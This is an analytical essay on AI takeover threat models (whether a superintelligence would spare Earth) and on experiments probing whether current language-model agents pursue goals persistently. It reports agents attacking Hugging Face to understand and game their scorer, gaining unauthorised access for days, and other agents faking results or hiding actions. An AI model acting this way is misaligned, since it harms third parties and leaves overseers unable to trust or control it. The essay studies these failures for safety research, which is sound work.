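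Some people who favour rapid AI development conclude that superintelligent machines would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answers that an agent with vast resources still needs a reason to give up even a tiny part of them. His example is Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but won't give a stranger $77.18, which is the same share of his fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light.

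Humans might not be able to buy sunlight from an AI through trade. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the law compares trade with no trade, not with taking the other country's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two, it would do better to seize them. Likewise, an AI would sell us sunlight only if we could use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the same sunlight.

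Whether the AI spares the Earth depends on whether it cares about humans at all, and on what form its concern takes. Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing the Earth, and let *w* be the value it places on human survival, as a share of the value of everything else it could achieve. It spares the Earth if *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is one in 2.2 billion, a *w* of one in a million is over 2,000 times what is needed. For a strict tiler *w* is zero, so it uses the Earth too, however little that gains.

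Slight concern might not take this form, though. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as a trillion paperclips. While it runs a factory, it will go to great trouble to protect people. But the Earth weighs about 6 × 10^27 grams, enough for that many one-gram paperclips if all of its material were usable. Once the AI could take the planet apart, it would gain far more by doing so than it would lose. A fixed concern that matters a lot to a weak agent becomes negligible as its options grow, unless its interest in paperclips levels off.

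### Soares and Christiano on indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. He argues, as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that asteroids would not divert such an AI from Earth, because it can take both. People would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun, even if it never touched them. They might also build a second superintelligence that could compete with the first, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

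The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that he thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, though he put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, because industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate people depend on. Keeping the Earth livable might delay it by closer to a month than a year. By Ord's estimates, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, which is within Christiano's range.

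Burning the biosphere would gain even less. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as it receives from a day's sunlight. If this were true of the whole planet, the biosphere would hold less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. A strong AI would also need few resources to guard against people. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

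He argues that keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it did so. Humanity would pay far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) to preserve nature or to avoid killing people it mostly doesn't care about. He sees many ways an AI with messy preferences could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it.

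Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he expects it to make an improved imitation of them, as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He counts that as killing us. He also thinks making an AI care slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The two therefore disagree less about the strict tiler than about how common such agents would be. Christiano considers it possible that an AI would kill people for resources out of complete indifference, but less likely than three other scenarios, none of which requires a tiling goal. Rival AIs at war might need to grab resources quickly, because a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share. A weak AI might kill many people during the takeover because it had no safer way to control them. An AI might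 also have some other preference that conflicts with our survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

Later estimates are just as speculative. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, predicts that a large fraction of people would die but calls extinction unlikely. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back if the AI's industry were slowly killing them.

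How much this matters depends on what one hopes to protect. Soares says that whether people die or end up on a spare asteroid makes little difference compared with losing the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. If those priorities are right, a strict tiler is a worse threat than an AI with a trace of kindness, even if both take 99.9999999% of everything.

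### Why simple models cannot settle the question

Kovarik and colleagues explain why it could be very hard to settle such disputes with a formal model. They study the claim that almost any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the claim is true, and ask what a model must contain before we can use it to find out.

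They illustrate this with a dispute about a rocket aimed at the Moon. A critic predicts that the rocket will miss because the Moon will move during the flight. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this objection, however precise it is in other ways. The argument for extinction has four steps, and a model must meet a requirement for each one.

| Step in the argument | What a model must contain | An example that lacks it |
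|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Humans and harm as complicated things, not basic labels | A game with two moves called "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that it can change or take apart almost anywhere | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game |
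| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | Some way to do so, such as persuading others, copying itself or tampering with the restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

The modeller must also have tried to represent reality fairly accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to work out nearly the best strategy for each goal. The real world meets every condition except this last one, while simple decision problems can meet it but usually lack several of the others. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so there may be no solvable model that meets them all. Experiments might avoid the mathematics, but they could require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger they were supposed to investigate.

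The models discussed so far have limitations. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, the agent can burn any usable cell, but it stands outside the universe, and the human region is a row of cells that nobody defends. The comparison of *w* with *c* assumes that "human survival" means the same to the AI as it does to us. It can therefore show that sparing people would take few resources, but not whether an AI that cared about "humans" would keep the real ones or make imitations. Soares and Christiano disagree about that second question.

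The tiling scenario is weak evidence about how a real AI would behave. It assumes an AI that pursues an additive goal to the extreme and that nobody can restrain. It shows what would follow from those assumptions, but gives no reason to think that a real AI would meet them. Harmless behaviour in a simple simulation should not reassure anyone either, because a program that races boats in a game can't cause human extinction there, whatever its goal is.

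Some critics think the problem is more basic. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", according to a list of replies in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. Kovarik and colleagues' argument partly supports that complaint, since there may be no safe way to test the whole claim. But they also suggest that researchers could split the claim into smaller questions and study those separately.

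The risk of tiling depends partly on whether training tends to produce additive goals. Evidence that it doesn't would make the paperclip universe less likely, but it would have very little bearing on the risk from an AI with sixteen open-ended goals, and none on the risk of a gradual loss of control. This is a practical reason to treat the threats separately, even though three of them would develop through mostly the same steps.

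## Do present AI systems pursue a single target in this way?

Present AI systems sometimes pursue a target well past the point where doing so is useful, but experiments have so far given no good evidence that any of them has the goal of filling the world with one thing.

To resemble the paperclip maker, a system would have to pursue the same target in different settings, continue once it had enough, and neglect everything else its users had asked it to look after. A program stuck in a loop also continues too long and neglects everything else, but it has no stable target, because it may get stuck on something different if someone restarts it under different conditions. A stable target is therefore the most telling of these signs. It is also the hardest to test for, because researchers have to watch the same system in many situations.

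Most of the experiments use large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Researchers call a model an agent when someone lets it take a series of actions towards a goal.

### Too much of one thing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) is the closest thing to a laboratory test of the paperclip scenario. It tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps per attempt. At each step, the model received a few numbers, chose an amount, and was shown its reward.

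| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity at a set level despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities at set levels | Both models often pushed one far above its level and neglected the other |
| Divide a limited amount between two quantities, each worth less the more of it there is | Both models often gave everything to one, though a hint about balance helped a lot |
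| Harvest food without harming its regrowth | One model harvested too little, and the other harvested too much but never used up the supply |

In one attempt at the second task, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to quantity B at step 31, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and B finished almost 11,000 units above its set level. By then, more of B only lowered the reward, so the model was certainly still pursuing B after it had enough. But it hadn't neglected everything else, since quantity A stayed within ten units of its set level at every step the paper prints.

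In one attempt at the third task, GPT-4o mini had ten units to divide between A and B at each step and a hint to balance them. It gave B 5 units, then 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and continued to give B all ten at every later step. B's total reached 1,105, while A's stopped at 125.

In both runs, the model seems to be continuing a number sequence, something text predictors do well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this "self-imitation drift" and think it could partly explain the runaway behaviour. They also suggest that the models fall back on maximising without limit because reinforcement learning usually rewards that, or that training adds up separate goals in a way that lets a model do well by pursuing only one. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

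Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta note in a longer account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that a model could fixate on A in one attempt and on B in another. This counts against a comparison with the paperclip maker, because a tiler would favour the same target every time. The success on the first task also shows that a model can keep to a finite target for 100 steps without building up endless safeguards, although the task gave it no way to build any.

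It is hard to say how common the failures are, because the paper gives examples but no total scores. Some attempts went well to the end. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Losing track of the goal

A tiler needs to keep its goal for a very long time, and language model agents have often failed to keep theirs through a single task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents strayed from a goal when their surroundings offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means. Every agent tested drifted more when the task was long and required it to adapt, and when someone pressed it to change course. The drift seemed to come partly from a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the record of earlier steps got longer.

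Newer agents keep to an assigned goal better than older ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models mostly do so under pressure, but often drift if they take over from a weaker agent that has already strayed. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (August 2026) still describes long-term commitment to a goal as difficult for agents because of distractions, accumulated errors and inherited drift.

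*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports distraction, in an agent that moves around a fully visible grid. Changing the grid without making the task harder did not hurt the agent's performance, and it handled intermediate goals well. But it was sensitive to objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to its task.

Long runs can also fail without a new goal taking over. Pihlakas and colleagues quote the results of Vending-Bench, a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which a model runs a vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

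These experiments test goals that people assigned. If a model abandoned an assigned goal because it had a lasting goal of its own, it should drift in the same direction whatever the task. The drift in these studies seems to depend much more on the agent's immediate context.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present evidence for more stable values. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first would count as indifferent.

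The largest models had surprisingly consistent preferences. An agent's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If coin tosses decided the three answers, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

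P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices.

A utility function can have many targets, however, and these covered politics, money, human lives and the welfare of AIs. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's.

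The study also gives some evidence about repetition. To compare amounts of different things, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the amount of one thing, and it often fitted very well. A strict tiler's curve would be a straight line. A model that added up logarithmic scores for different things would want some of each, like the agent with the utility 2 ln a + ln b. But the researchers fitted each curve separately, so they did not test how a model would divide resources between two things.

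The results are less clear on whether models value the end or the whole course of events. In one test, a situation could lead to a good or a bad final state. If the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0, a situation with a 70% chance of leading to the good state should be worth 0.7. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better, which suggests that they treat some states as means to others. But the test covered only value in the final states, so it can't show that models care about nothing else.

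In another test, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum n months away counts 1/(1 + kn) times as much as the same sum today. An agent that discounts this way can change its plans as time passes. If k is 0.1, the agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, but prefers $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months. Humans also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the model may have picked up the pattern from human writing.

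These findings all concern models' answers, which may differ from their actions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to disfavor outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, whereas a paperclip maker would favor such power whenever it was useful. They did disfavor having their values reversed, especially strongly held ones. Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals predicts this, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show that present models resist changes.

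### Systematic or erratic failures

A system with a wrong but stable goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems do. They split a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" means the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose a customer orders ten paperclips from each of three machines.

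| Paperclips delivered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 10 or 18, equally often | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The machine that always delivers 14 behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the one that delivers 6 or 14 is right on average but unreliable.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate on average,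 but their errors were much more erratic.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

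Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the tiling scenario, but it is weaker than it sounds, because error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 4, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though it has become more reliable.

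They also argue that almost no possible systems would optimise for a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect to get such a system without considerable effort. But training does not pick systems at random, and developers work hard to make agents that reach goals.

The choice of tasks further limits the conclusion. Every task used to measure bias had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals matched what people wanted. The tiling scenario is about cases where they don't match. The researchers worry that in those cases the gap between the training goal and the intended one would become the main source of error, because the other sources would shrink as models improved.

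### The Hugging Face incident

The most striking example of persistence is an accident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether an agent had passed, and less by stealing correct answers. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and were looking for another way to pass. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that learning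 how the scorer worked was the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning. Others sought solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and credentials.

The agents kept at this for days, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They resembled Soares's broom, which keeps fetching water because it can't be sure the cauldron is full. Within hours, the agents had answers that METR thinks would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check. Unlike the broom, the agents had a good reason for doubt, because their instructions claimed that they would fail if they used any other approach.

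A narrow and temporary aim was therefore enough to make agents seek access to things they had no permission to use, much as the theorems about resources would suggest. The incident gives no sign that the agents wanted the world to be in any particular state after the test. Some agents also cared about more than their own scores, since they risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, although several of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

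METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and calls "highly persistent", so they may not be typical. The other 5% or so were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of those they were studying. The conclusion about motive is the best available, but it isn't certain.

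Other agents have also acted against their users' wishes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions a report that documented 44 such incidents, some involving made-up results or attempts to hide what the agent had done. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular parts of reinforcement learning cause this behaviour.

### Why reward need not become the goal

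Agents that go to such lengths for a passing score do not necessarily value reward for its own sake. Turner argued against that kind of inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

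The argument rests on what reward does during training. In the simplest method of the kind Turner has in mind, each reward changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot is equally likely to walk towards a pizza or towards a wall, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the pizza. In a network with one adjustable number and a step size of 1, a single reward raises the chance of walking to the pizza from 50% to about 62%.

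The reward determines how much the network changes, but the robot doesn't have to know that the reward exists. After enough training it might want pizza, or anything that smells like pizza, or the reward itself. All of these produce the same behaviour as long as pizza and reward come together, just as many rules about smiles fit the same photographs. Turner's argument therefore implies that developers can't infer the learned goal from the reward, and it gives no assurance that the goal will be good.

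In September 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns training methods that reinforce actions directly, without a model of the environment. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the best one does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a similar objection by the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post calls for proofs or experiments to show which ones.

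By Turner's definition, the Hugging Face incident does not show that the agents were reward optimizers. Agents with impossible tasks could only pass dishonestly or fail, so they could not choose between doing the task and getting the score. A better test would be to give an agent a task it can do and observe whether it still prefers a score it hasn't earned.

### Longer tasks and stronger training

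One reply to the evidence of drift and erratic failure is that it comes from systems trained mostly on short tasks. Training an agent to work for days rewards it for recovering from mistakes and returning to its aim after an interruption. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR attributed the growing length of tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. At that time, leading models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. Newer models can handle tasks many times longer, so the 2025 studies of drift may already understate how steadily agents can work.

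The reply is convincing about persistence within a task but much less so about lasting goals, because an agent can work on one assignment for a week and then work just as hard on the opposite one. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would treat every assignment as a chance to make more of them, or at least to get into a position to make them later.

*Utility Engineering* gives the best evidence that a model keeps the same values from one question to the next. The models had many such values, and the larger ones had firmer preferences across the whole range of outcomes. This fits poorly with Ngo's argument that greater intelligence favours simple goals, though the models in the study were far less capable than the AIs he had in mind.

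None of these systems has shown all the signs of a tiler at once. A more direct experiment would be to give one model many unrelated tasks, each with more resources than it needs, and record what the model does with the surplus. If it kept using the surplus for the same thing, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal. But a capable model might recognise the experiment and hide its goal.
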